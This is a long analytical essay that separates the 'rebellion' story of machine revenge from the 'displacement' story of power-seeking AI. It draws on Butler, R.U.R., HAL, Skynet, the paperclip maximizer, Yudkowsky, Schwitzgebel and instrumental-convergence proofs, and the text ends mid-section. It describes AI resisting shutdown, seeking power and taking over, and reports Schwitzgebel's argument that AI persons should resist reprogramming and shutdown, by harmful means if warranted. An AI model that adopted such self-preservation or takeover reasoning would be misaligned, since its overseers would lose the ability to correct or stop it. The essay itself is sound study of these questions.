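# Whether machines smarter than humans would have reason to eradicate them, and how this differs from a robot rebellion

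## Telling the two stories apart

The fear that machines will one day destroy or replace humanity is older than the computer. It appears in an 1860s newspaper, a 1920s play and many films, and since the 2010s well-known scientists and heads of technology companies have voiced it too. But people who share the fear often imagine quite different events. In the *rebellion story*, machines attack their makers because of how those makers treated or ranked them. In the *displacement story*, a more capable system removes or supplants humanity while pursuing its own goals, or through competition, without needing a grievance.

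The two stories also tend to feature different machines. The rebellion story usually has an *ordinary robot*, which people built to serve them and which is no more capable overall than a human. The best-known modern versions of the displacement story have a *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The leading AI systems of 2026 are mostly *language models*, which developers train on large amounts of human text. A warning about these systems may rest on either story.

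Anyone judging a warning about machines eradicating humans needs to know which story it is based on, because evidence about one can be irrelevant to the other. For example, proof that machines cannot resent anything would refute most versions of the rebellion story but would not weaken the displacement story.

### Butler's successors without malice

*Darwin Among the Machines*, by Samuel Butler, is an early and fairly complete telling of the displacement story. The *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, printed it as a letter signed Cellarius on 13 June 1863. Butler, an English writer who was then running sheep in New Zealand, had read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* with enthusiasm, and in the letter he applied Darwin's ideas to machinery. He wrote that plants had followed minerals, animals had followed plants, and a mechanical kingdom was now following the animals, with the lever as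 its primitive ancestor and the giant steamship *Great Eastern* as a recent descendant.

He replaced natural selection with usefulness to people. Humans keep and improve the machines that serve them well and let the others die out, as they might one day give up clocks for watches. The machines in the letter therefore gain their position by being useful, without plotting. People create their own successors through a series of sensible improvements and eventually find that they have become the inferior race.

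Butler insisted that these successors would be free of malice, with no evil passions, jealousy or avarice. He expected people to live under them as horses and dogs live under people, comfortably and probably better than at present. His reason was that the machines would need us. Humans would have to feed and repair them and, above all, build new ones, so the machines would be as badly off without people as the people of Britain would be if every other animal in the country died. This reassurance holds only while machines cannot reproduce without help, and Butler conceded in the same passage that machines already helped make machines and that people had every interest in taking this further.

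In the letter, people lose control. Writers on AI now call this *disempowerment*, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, which need not involve anyone's death. Butler's remedy, however, is violent. He called for immediate war to the death, in which people would destroy every machine without exception and return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone objected that this was no longer possible, he took the objection as proof that the servitude had already begun. The machines have not yet harmed anyone, but humans are to strike first because they fear what the machines will become.

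It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. He imagines steam engines courting, and in a footnote he gives the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as an example of a vestigial organ. Two years after the 1863 letter, he took the opposite position in the same newspaper, in a piece printed next to the letter in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He now called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures with their own identity, and described them as extra limbs. On this view, an umbrella or a railway train extends the body of whoever uses it, and the differences that matter are between people who can afford many such limbs and people who cannot. People still disagree over these two views, and someone who thinks of AI systems as limbs will worry about the people who use them.

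### What the robots want in *R.U.R.*

The rebellion story owes much of its modern form, and the word *robot*, to a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that appeared in 1920 and opened in Prague in January 1921. English-speaking audiences came to know it through an altered version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). The robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal, which workers at an island factory mix in troughs. The firm sells them for $150 each, and each one replaces two and a half workmen.

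People usually remember the plot as a slave revolt, and the technology analyst Jordan reads it that way in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*. He traces the word to *robota*, the forced labor of serfs, and sees the play's robots as the first of many slaves to resist their condition. Much in the text supports him. The managers send any robot that breaks down in a fit to the stamping mill to be ground up. Dr. Gall, the head of the experimental department, is making nerves that will let robots feel pain, for what he calls industrial reasons, since a robot that feels pain will stop damaging itself. When the robot Radius smashes some statues, he tells Helena, the wife of the general manager Domin, that he will not work for her and that she can have him destroyed. After the robots' victory, Radius says, in the translation Jordan quotes, that mankind had given them too little life.

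But besides refusing a master, Radius wants to be one. When Helena offers to put him in charge of many robots, he answers that he wants to be master over people. A slave who wanted only freedom would be satisfied if his owners left him alone, but Radius would not.

Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, works from the Czech text and also emphasizes Radius's wish to be master. Czech speakers can leave out the word for "I", and Radius omits it when he says that he wants no master and wants to be master of others, but includes it when he claims mastery over humans. Kinyon thinks he wants recognition in Hegel's sense, the standing that a master has only if someone acknowledges him. On that reading, the massacre defeats its own purpose, since the dead cannot acknowledge anyone. Kinyon also points out that Selver's 1923 English version cuts a second robot leader, Damon, and gives some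 of his lines to Radius, which makes its epilogue poor evidence about Radius in particular. The exchange about masters, however, is in the Czech.

Dr. Gall blames his own work for the revolt. While the robots surround the house, he confesses that for three years he has been secretly changing some of them, chiefly their irritability, and that these robots now know they are superior and hate everything human. He did it because Helena asked him to, hoping that robots who were more like people would understand people better and could not hate them. Busman, the business manager, thinks this makes no difference, because Gall changed only a few hundred robots, about one for every million of the old kind. Busman blames the number of robots. They were bound to be stronger than humans some day, and the firm brought that day closer by making more of them because customers kept ordering more.

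The play does not settle this argument, and perhaps it does not have to, because Gall is explaining why some robots would want to revolt and Busman is explaining why a revolt would succeed. The plot summary printed with the English version combines the two explanations, with the few hundred altered robots being enough to supply the ringleaders and the rest supplying the numbers.

In the parts of the manifesto that the managers read aloud, the robots declare themselves stronger, more intelligent and more highly developed than man, whom they call a parasite. They don't complain about pain or the stamping mill. They order one another to kill every man and woman, save the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work. "Parasite" could be a worker's insult for an idle owner or a cold description of something that consumes and contributes nothing. The robots' one act of mercy is ambiguous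 in the same way. They spare Alquist, the builder, because he works with his hands as they do, but Radius immediately tells him that he will build for them.

The humans are dying out even without the revolt. Before it reaches the island, Helena reads in a week-old newspaper that there have again been no births. Gall tells her that with so many robots in the world, people are becoming superfluous after thirty years of competition. The universities have petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want robots for their armies, and manufacturers are ordering them in huge numbers. Jordan correctly notes that the humans were doomed even before Radius led the revolt. Robots were already displacing them, without hatred on either side, and this would have led to the same end more slowly.

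The victory is a disaster for the robots too. Helena has burned the formula for making them, everyone who might have reconstructed it is dead, and the only human left is a builder who knows no chemistry. Eight million robots die in a year. Butler had pointed out that machines which depend on people to reproduce would be badly off without them, and Čapek's robots discover this after the killing.

### Final goals, grievances and paperclips

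Four terms help separate the two stories. A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, a person who wants to cure patients has an instrumental reason to pass exams. A *grievance* is a motive to harm someone because of a past wrong, whether or not the harm serves any further goal. *Indifference* means giving human survival no weight, for or against. It may look like cruelty to the people it harms, but unlike a cruel agent, an indifferent one doesn't care what happens to them.

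The standard example of indifference is the *paperclip maximizer*, an AI system whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes how such a system, at a roughly human level of ability, might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. It would also work on increasing its own intelligence, since a more intelligent system gets more paperclips. In this account, it eventually destroys humanity as a side effect of using up resources that people need to live. The article *Frankenstein’s paperclips*, on Innovation Toronto, quotes Bostrom's description of the last stage, in which the system turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The deliberately silly example is meant to show that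 an AI system need not have a human-like psychology.

The argument that smarter machines would have reason to eradicate humans rests on two claims that philosophers dispute. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, including a pointless one. Some critics reply that a system which surpasses people in every domain would surpass them in ethics too, and would see that making paperclips does not justify destroying a planet. Defenders of the thesis answer that a system can understand an ethical argument and still not care about it. The other claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

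The paperclip maximizer is also an extreme case of *misalignment*, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Its makers presumably wanted it to produce some paperclips to sell without killing anyone. It differs from Radius mainly in that nobody has wronged it.

### The sorting table

Six questions are enough to sort most scenarios, and most warnings, between the two stories.

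| Question | Rebellion story | Displacement story |
|---|---|---|
| What does the machine want? | Revenge, freedom from its makers, or their place at the top | Something else, in which human survival has no weight |
| What did humans do to it? | They owned it, hurt it or ranked it below themselves | Possibly nothing wrong; they gave it a bad goal, or they were in the way |
| Is human death the end, a means or a side effect? | The end, if the motive is revenge; a means, if it is freedom or rank | A side effect, or a means of removing an obstacle; there may be no deaths at all |
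| Would kind treatment prevent it? | It might, if bad treatment was the cause | No |
| How much superiority does the machine need? | Not much, if it has numbers, weapons or a position of trust | A great deal for one system acting alone; less where many systems slowly out-compete people |
| Does it need feelings? | It needs resentment or pride, or something that works like them | No |

The row on kind treatment probably separates the stories best, because whoever gives the warning has to name a cause to answer it. If decent conditions and some respect would have prevented the conflict, the machine was reacting to how people treated it. A paperclip maximizer would keep trying to make paperclips however well people treated it. The row on superiority is less reliable, because Čapek's ordinary robots kill nearly everyone and Butler's machines take over without any one of them having to be clever.

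For a rebellion, a machine has to do more than register damage. It has to resent someone for the damage and be willing to accept losses to get even. People do this readily, partly because evolution favored ancestors who hit back, but nobody has to build the tendency into a machine. The displacement story doesn't require a machine to resent anyone or retaliate. It requires a machine that steers effectively toward some goal or, in Butler's gradual version, only machines that people keep finding useful.

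Some harms fit neither story because the machine had no motive of its own. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 1996) starts with a 1981 newspaper clipping about the death of a repairman at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. He had failed to follow the instructions for shutting down a malfunctioning robotic arm, which pushed him against a milling machine and crushed him. This was an industrial accident, though the headline described the death as a robot killing a repairman.

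The table also doesn't cover obedient machines. In *R.U.R.*, long before the manifesto, people give robots guns to use against workmen who have been smashing the robots, and governments later buy robots as soldiers. Helena's newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. Those robots were obeying their owners, so a warning about such killing is about the owners.

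### HAL, Skynet and the paperclip maximizer

Two film computers come up constantly in discussions of dangerous AI, and neither is as simple as its reputation.

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and kills most of the crew. A writer for Reactor argues that HAL is not evil and cares only about completing the mission. The mission requires HAL to lie to the astronauts Bowman and Poole, which goes against its programming. Killing the crew resolves the conflict because it leaves nobody to lie to. The film also gives HAL a second motive, since it finds out that the two astronauts have talked about disconnecting it. On either account, the killings are a means to an end. Consistent orders might have prevented them, but better treatment would not have, because the astronauts were already civil to HAL.

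Skynet is the military computer of the *Terminator* films. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, not only those on the enemy side. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the attack begins when Skynet becomes self-aware and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires its missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

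| Question | *R.U.R.* | HAL 9000 | Skynet | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it want? | Mastery over people; to go on working | To complete its mission | To go on running | Paperclips |
| What did humans do to it? | Owned the robots and ground up the ones that broke down | Gave it clashing orders, then planned to disconnect it | Tried to switch it off | Gave it a careless goal |
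| Is human death the end, a means or a side effect? | The manifesto makes it an end; the epilogue makes it a means to mastery | A means | A means | A side effect; a means if people resist |
| Would kind treatment prevent it? | Doubtful | No | Only if it included leaving the machine on | No |
| How much superiority does it have? | Numbers and weapons | Control of one ship | Control of nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
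| Does it need feelings? | Gall thinks so, Busman does not | No | No | No |

Only the paperclip maximizer fits a single column throughout, because Bostrom invented it to make a point. *R.U.R.* fits partly in each. Its robots rebel over a real grievance, but they want more than redress. Like a paperclip maximizer, they also keep producing after the last customers are dead. In the epilogue, a robot reports that they have dug up a billion tons of coal, that nine million spindles run day and night, and that there is no longer room for all the goods, and Alquist asks whom it is all for.

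The *R.U.R.* column says "doubtful" because the play doesn't settle whether kind treatment would have prevented the revolt. Helena saves Radius from the stamping mill, and he goes on to lead the revolt, which seems to suggest that kindness fails. When the managers remember this, Gall asks whether a robot can be grateful. But one pardon is a poor test of kind treatment, since Radius was still property afterward, like the robots that the firm sold all over the world. The robots in the play are never freed and paid wages, as Helena's Humanity League had proposed, and it isn't clear that this would have worked on a robot who wanted to rule people.

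### Where pre-emption fits

HAL and Skynet are hard to place in the table for the same reason. Both act at least partly from *pre-emption*, attacking first because they expect to be attacked or switched off. The philosopher LaBossiere, in *Sci-Fi AI*, finds two usual motives for robot rebellions in fiction. In some stories, humans mistreat the robots, who rebel for the same reasons people do. In others, a military AI decides that its creators are a potential threat and acts in what it takes to be self-defense. He classes both as rebellion, which is fair as a description of the genre.

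LaBossiere's account groups together machines with different motives. His safeguard against the mistreated robot is to treat it well and not enslave it, though he recognizes that companies would want such machines largely because they could own them instead of employing them. This safeguard doesn't address the military computer, which nobody has exploited in any ordinary sense. He also groups the military cases with Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety", in which killer robots attack anyone who is not wearing an identification device. Those robots are following a crude rule for picking targets, not defending themselves.

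Pre-emption resembles the rebellion story in that the machine is responding to people. Skynet has no reason to launch unless people try to switch it off. It resembles the displacement story in that the machine needs no resentment, because a system with any final goal it cannot reach while switched off has an instrumental reason to stay on, however people have treated it. This is why the paperclip maximizer's cell on human death has two entries. People who merely stand on useful land die as a side effect, while people who try to stop the machine are obstacles that it has a reason to deal with first.

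LaBossiere himself doubts that an AI would see its creators as a threat after they had handed over much of their own military to it. He thinks it would more likely fear destruction in a war between countries. It might then work with its counterparts abroad to abolish war, possibly by getting rid of humanity. In a milder version, the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defense computer link up and impose peace by taking control of the world. This is misalignment followed by disempowerment, with very little rebellion, because the computers do prevent war, as they were built to do.

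A grievance is about something people did, while pre-emption is about something they might do, so the two motives can be separated when a scenario mixes them. If people had always treated a machine well but could still switch it off, it would have no grievance but would still have a reason to strike first. If people had instead abused the machine for years and then permanently lost every means of harming it or switching it off, and the machine knew this, it would no longer have that reason. In that case, a vengeful machine would still have its reason to attack, and a paperclip maximizer would still have a use for the land, metal and energy. Skynet, as *Terminator 2* presents it, could leave everyone alone, but people would be safe from it only because they had given up control over it, which is close to the position of Butler's horses and dogs.

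## Testing the claim that a mistreated machine would take revenge

The rebellion story usually needs a machine with a grievance. Suppose a company works a robot until its joints fail. To take revenge on humanity, the robot would have to see this as a wrong done to it, not just as wear, and blame someone for it. It would have to want to hit back even if it gained nothing by doing so. Finally, it would have to extend the blame from the company to people in general, most of whom have never met it.

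People go through these steps so fast that they feel like a single step, but a machine could stop at any of them. For example, a laptop that shuts down when it overheats registers damage and limits it, but nobody thinks it blames the person who left it in the sun.

### Punching an AI in the nose

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) examined most of these assumptions by imagining that someone walks up to an AI and punches it in the nose. Yudkowsky wrote the book-length paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted to separate the traits any mind would have from those only humans have. He wasn't trying to reassure anyone about AI, since he thought the future of humanity was at stake.

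When someone punches a human, adrenaline rises and the hands form fists before any thought. The young AI in the thought experiment merely notices that a fist has bumped into its nose. Since this was bad and might happen again, it looks for a way to prevent the next one. For that it needs some idea of what caused the punch, and Yudkowsky sets out the chain:

1. The human has some unknown goal.
2. To serve that goal, she wants to damage the AI.
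3. To damage the AI, she decides to punch it.
4. She aims her fist at the place where the AI's nose is.
5. The fist travels toward that place, and the nose stays there.
6. The fist hits the nose.
7. The AI suffers damage.

The AI then looks for a link in the causal chain that it can change. An infant AI knows nothing about human goals, so it picks the position of its own nose and decides not to stand there next time. An AI with more experience of people realizes that the fist would follow it. It can instead try to block the collision, stop the human from deciding to punch, or remove the motive that started the chain. Yudkowsky imagines it asking the attacker whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. Once a programmer has explained that the punch served no good purpose, the AI asks the attacker to please stop wanting to punch it.

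When Yudkowsky says that the AI singles out one link as being "to blame", he means only the link it would adjust to prevent another punch, which for the infant AI is in effect its own nose. People, by contrast, can keep blaming someone long after there is nothing left to prevent.

Hitting back would not be an obvious option for an AI that a human has punched, because returning the punch would in itself only harm a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Yudkowsky compares it to responding to a fire alarm by changing one's shirt.

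His second example makes it harder to see how the AI would take the attack personally. An AI controls a city's traffic. To reduce congestion it has to model it, which takes at least 512 gigabytes of memory. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte, the closest equivalent to punching a human traffic controller. The AI can tell that this interferes with its modeling and therefore with the traffic. But it has no obvious way to tell that the attacker is targeting "the AI", rather than objecting to memory chips or wanting longer traffic jams. Its plans refer to many parts of its own machinery, but those parts are not necessarily labeled "me".

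Yudkowsky thinks that human goals revolve around an "I" because natural selection worked on individuals, and that an AI's goals need not revolve around anything. If someone pointed at such an AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn around to see what was behind it. It wouldn't need pain either. An AI that breaks a toe can reason that putting more stress on the toe would make it worse at crossing rooms, and walk accordingly, which is all that Dr. Gall wanted his pain nerves to achieve in *R.U.R.*

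### Why the machine would have to reinvent retaliation

To see why retaliation might be useful, the AI would need several ideas that people are born with or pick up very early. It might learn from chess that two players can want exactly opposite things, and then notice that the same is true of itself and its attacker. Game theory could supply tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. But this would only suggest hitting back as an option. To justify it, the AI would have to understand that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, which is true only of attackers who think about the consequences. It would also have to consider how retaliating could harm it. Yudkowsky expects that a crowd watching an AI punch a human would call for the AI's death, and he suggests that one of the programmers punch the attacker instead.

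People inherited the urge to retaliate without the reasoning about deterrence behind it, so they feel it even where retaliation does no good. Genes can't store an argument, and neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, are too slow for anyone to work through one in the middle of a fight. A computer that performs two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning every time. Yudkowsky guesses that turning the conclusion into a reflex would make the AI's response at most about 1 percent faster. The reflex would also sometimes make the AI hit back when this damaged its own goals. He concludes that the AI would almost certainly retaliate only when doing so served its goals.

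Such an AI could have an instrumental reason to hit back, such as deterring further attacks, but it would have no grievance. The difference matters if the worry is extinction, because deterrence requires survivors who learn from it. A machine that killed everyone so that nobody could punch it again would be acting pre-emptively.

Yudkowsky says little about whether an AI abused by one person would blame all of humanity, but his chain of causes suggests it would not, because the chain leads back to one person and her motive. The AI might predict that other people who hate machines will also attack it, and take precautions against them. But if it predicts well, it would distinguish the people who pull out its memory from the programmers who are improving it, so its predictions would not justify condemning the whole species.

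Yudkowsky is even more dismissive of political revolt, and calls the idea of a machine burning with hidden resentment "outright silly". He writes that for millions of years, tribal politics did much to determine who got food and mates. Humans therefore evolved emotions for detecting exploitation, resenting it, resenting low status and overthrowing the chief when they had a chance. He immediately corrects "overthrow" to "replace", which fits Radius's wish in R.U.R. to be master. That wish looks like a very human ambition. Even an AI that is trying to exterminate humanity, Yudkowsky says, will not make speeches about how humans have become obsolete like the dinosaurs.

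### Dominance, evolution and what the argument leaves standing

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have made a related argument about the wish to rule, rather than the wish for revenge. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) complains that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He attributes history's megalomaniacs to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate.

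LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued along the same lines in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive for dominance any more than horns do. People tend to assume that the two go together because intelligence helped our ancestors to gain rank and reproduce. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador also compare the sexes in other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, although males sometimes fight over females. Since the two sexes of a species presumably don't differ much in intelligence, something else must explain the fighting.

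Neither essay discusses revenge, but the argument carries over. A machine without our ancestry has no urge to get even by default.

The qualification "by default" matters because natural selection is not the only kind of selection. A philosophy paper, *The Selfish Machine*, discusses the optimists' claim that AI escapes the vices of evolved creatures. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, suggests that an unfeeling system which rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself. This seems right, but self-preservation is very different from resentment. Developers also select among systems, as people do in Butler's letter, and they would probably soon drop a product that took offense at its customers.

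Yudkowsky considered what would happen if someone bred AIs deliberately. If their goals could mutate while developers selected them for solving problems, he expected the result to be an AI that simply wanted to solve the problem in front of it. To reproduce the self-serving beliefs of human politicians, a developer would have to recreate a social life with rivals, lies and some equivalent of the facial expressions that reveal lying.

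All this counts heavily against a machine that rebels out of pride or spite, but it does not refute the displacement story, which depends on neither. When Pinker says that goals are separate from intelligence, he comes close to the orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", and the fear is that people will set a bad one. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes a version of the traffic controller that has such a goal. It values only smooth traffic and starts running over pedestrians to increase speeds, not out of fanaticism but because it has no notion that running people over is bad.

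Pinker has a separate answer to this kind of case, based on engineering rather than evolution. He thinks the worry wrongly assumes that AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. In his view, progress is slow and engineers will be able to make corrections at every stage. His claim about speed has become much less plausible since 2015.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* tries to extend the evolutionary argument to instrumental convergence. It argues that people who expect machines to resist being turned off are treating them too much like living things, since a properly designed AI system has conditional goals that people control from outside. If designers can reliably build such systems, that would be a good reason for calm. But the lack of an evolutionary history does not by itself show that a machine would accept being turned off, because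 staying on may help it achieve its goals even if it has no survival instinct.

The absence of human emotions could also make matters worse. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, which disagrees with Yudkowsky, points out that we might be largely unable to understand a robot whose psychology differed so much from ours. A being without longings like ours could not understand ours, and so could not be our friend. People who feel no resentment toward a stranger usually still have some sympathy for him, but a machine without resentment might also lack sympathy.

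### What language models learn from human revenge

Yudkowsky admitted in 2001 that his thought experiment had a weak point, since an advanced AI was unlikely to have to reinvent retaliation. It would have read the internet's archives and found thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back. He made this point in passing, but it is now the best objection to his argument, because developers train language models on human writing, which is full of feuds, betrayals and people getting even.

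Yudkowsky's general reply to such objections was that complicated instincts don't appear in source code by themselves. But a language model's conduct comes mainly from training, not from code that programmers write. Training adjusts the model until it predicts human text well, which requires predicting what people say and do after someone has wronged them. Such a model doesn't start as the blank slate he described. It has material for every part of the rebellion story, including the step from condemning one abuser to condemning all humans, which is common in stories of robot uprisings.

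There is some evidence that models draw on these stories. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training texts most influenced a model's answers. In cases where an early AI assistant seemed to play the part of a misaligned AI, these texts were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like humans, often with some desire for self-preservation. In one case, an answer resisting shutdown seemed to derive from a passage about a human's will to survive. Language models may also distinguish harm to themselves from harm to others. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found an internal pattern that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering.

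A language model can probably imitate resentment, but that doesn't mean it has any. An actor can play an avenger every night without resenting the man he pretends to stab. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot that talks about wanting to survive is likewise playing a character with a survival instinct, or more strictly a mixture of such characters, and has no agenda of its own.

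A machine that resented its mistreatment should behave differently from one that imitated resentment. Resentment, or anything that works like it, is about a particular wrong. It would persist when the subject changed, and the machine would accept losses to act on it. Imitated resentment depends on the scenario the machine is given, so it should disappear when someone changes the scenario. It could also appear when a user merely describes a wrong that never took place.

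In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which it had to maintain and could lose. A chatbot's continued existence doesn't depend on what it says the way a living thing's depends on maintaining its body. If Di Paolo is right, an insult probably cannot matter to a language model. But his theory doesn't rule out that a model might act as if it cared.

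Whether a machine's revenge is real or role-played may not matter to the people it harms. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the argument that an intelligent system will naturally try to preserve itself and gather power, but she told Quanta Magazine that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". A vengeful speech on a screen does little harm, but a system that can move money or delete files may also carry out the revenge it describes.

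Revenge copied from humans might be even less restrained than human revenge. Yudkowsky notes that human instincts usually lead people to punch back rather than shoot, because other instincts hold them in check. A fairly stupid AI that took "punch back" from human literature might instead try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it anymore. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses the label "acting distressed" for a similar pair of reactions, in which a language model responds to a hostile user with either despair or insults. Models don't always react in these ways. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subjected eight assistants to escalating verbal abuse and found that some withdrew while others kept working, though their scoring had no category for retaliation.

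A machine that is only imitating a vengeful character is unlikely to exterminate humanity. That would require it to pursue a plan for a long time, in many different situations and against resistance, and a role that changes with the scene probably wouldn't last. Training that made the role permanent would be more worrying, because a system that acted vengefully in every situation would be hard to distinguish from one that really wanted revenge. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* acknowledges that the line between the model and its characters may start to break down, and notes that some forms of training on human feedback make chatbots more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation. Even a system with a permanent vengeful role would still need the means to carry out its revenge.

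### Whether a mistreated machine would be right to rebel

Some people who say that machines will rise up against us also mean that we would deserve it. This is a moral claim, so it needs a moral argument. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes one in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025). He uses "person" for an AI system with moral standing similar to a human's, for example because it can suffer, enjoy things and reason. He doesn't claim that any such system exists, and he thinks it is optimistic to expect that we will know how to identify one within a century.

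He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that a safe and aligned system cannot reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression. Because he thinks any system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both, he concludes that no such system should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel defends the second premise, which is the controversial one, by appealing to self-respect, which he understands as recognizing one's own moral worth. He argues that it would be odd to respect every person except oneself. His main example is Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), who wants only to serve the girl she belongs to and would gladly die for her. A more extreme case is the cow in one of Douglas Adams's comic novels, which recommends parts of its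 own body to diners and then goes off to shoot itself. Both are content, but Schwitzgebel thinks their makers wronged them by designing them to undervalue themselves.

An AI with self-respect might still choose humble work. Schwitzgebel describes a custodian at his university who has cleaned the student cafeteria since the 1980s, reads in the evenings, rides his motorcycle through the desert on weekends and wants little more. A robot that chose such a life for similar reasons would be neither safe nor aligned, because it would leave if conditions turned bad and would not give up its motorcycle just because someone wanted it. He thinks AI persons should be able to revolt violently if people treated them badly enough, and perhaps would have a duty to. They should also be inclined to resist shutdown and reprogramming, by harmful means if the situation warranted it.

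A classical utilitarian could reject this, as Schwitzgebel admits, because a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering. Others may feel that giving AI persons self-respect isn't worth even a small chance that they become violent. Schwitzgebel replies that we should then not build such persons at all. Developers can still build safe and aligned systems, provided they know that the systems lack humanlike moral standing. He would make an exception if creating one safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity.

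None of this predicts what a machine would do. If Klara's owners abused her, she would have every right to resist but would never think of it, so owners can't take a lack of complaints as a sign that they are treating such machines well. A language model with no feelings and no moral standing could imitate a machine seeking revenge and do serious damage without any justification. We therefore learn little about the danger from how owners treat a machine until we know how the machine works.

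Yudkowsky thinks that a machine will not value itself unless someone gives it that trait, and Schwitzgebel argues on moral grounds that designers should give it to any AI persons they create. If designers did so and owners then mistreated those AI persons, those machines would fit the rebellion story. But Schwitzgebel defends resistance to oppressors, which has a purpose and can stop when the oppression stops. His argument does not support revenge for its own sake or killing people who had no part in the oppression.

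## Testing the claim that almost any goal gives reason to seek power

A machine that resents nobody could still have a reason to take control away from people. Whatever its goal, it will probably achieve more by staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing interference. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he used it to argue that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

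Whether a machine would use its power to kill is a separate matter. The part of the argument that leads up to power has four premises:

1. Orthogonality: high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a machine's intelligence does not guarantee that it will care about people.
2. Convergence: for almost any final goal, more power makes success more likely. Power here includes staying in operation, resources, information and freedom from interference.
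3. Pursuit: a capable machine will act on this reason and seek power.
4. Scale: it will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control over its future.

In his 2012 definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom calls a means convergent if having it would make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations. The same definition includes his inference that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this inference needs its own defense. He also adds a premise about how much power a machine would seek, because it could seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity.

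The best-known example of convergence comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a robot with the job of fetching coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct. But this reason is small and lasts only until the coffee arrives, and controlling a country would add very little to the robot's chances of delivering it.

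The orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals machines will have, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Much of the dispute is about what to assume about those goals.

### Why most goals favor staying on

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and end up permanently in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. Its final goal gives each of these four end states a value, but we know nothing about that goal. We can represent our ignorance by drawing each value independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state then has the same chance of getting the highest value, so staying on is best for three goals in four. With *n* end states other than shutdown, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), so with 99 it is 99 goals in 100.

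None of these goals includes survival. The robot has a reason to stay on because shutdown is a single outcome, while staying on lets it choose among several.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result of this kind. They describe the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent whose actions move it between them. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward. To work out what holds for "most" goals, they take a goal, shuffle its rewards among the states, and count the results. If the rewards in the robot example are 9, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, and in the other 18 the robot does best by staying on.

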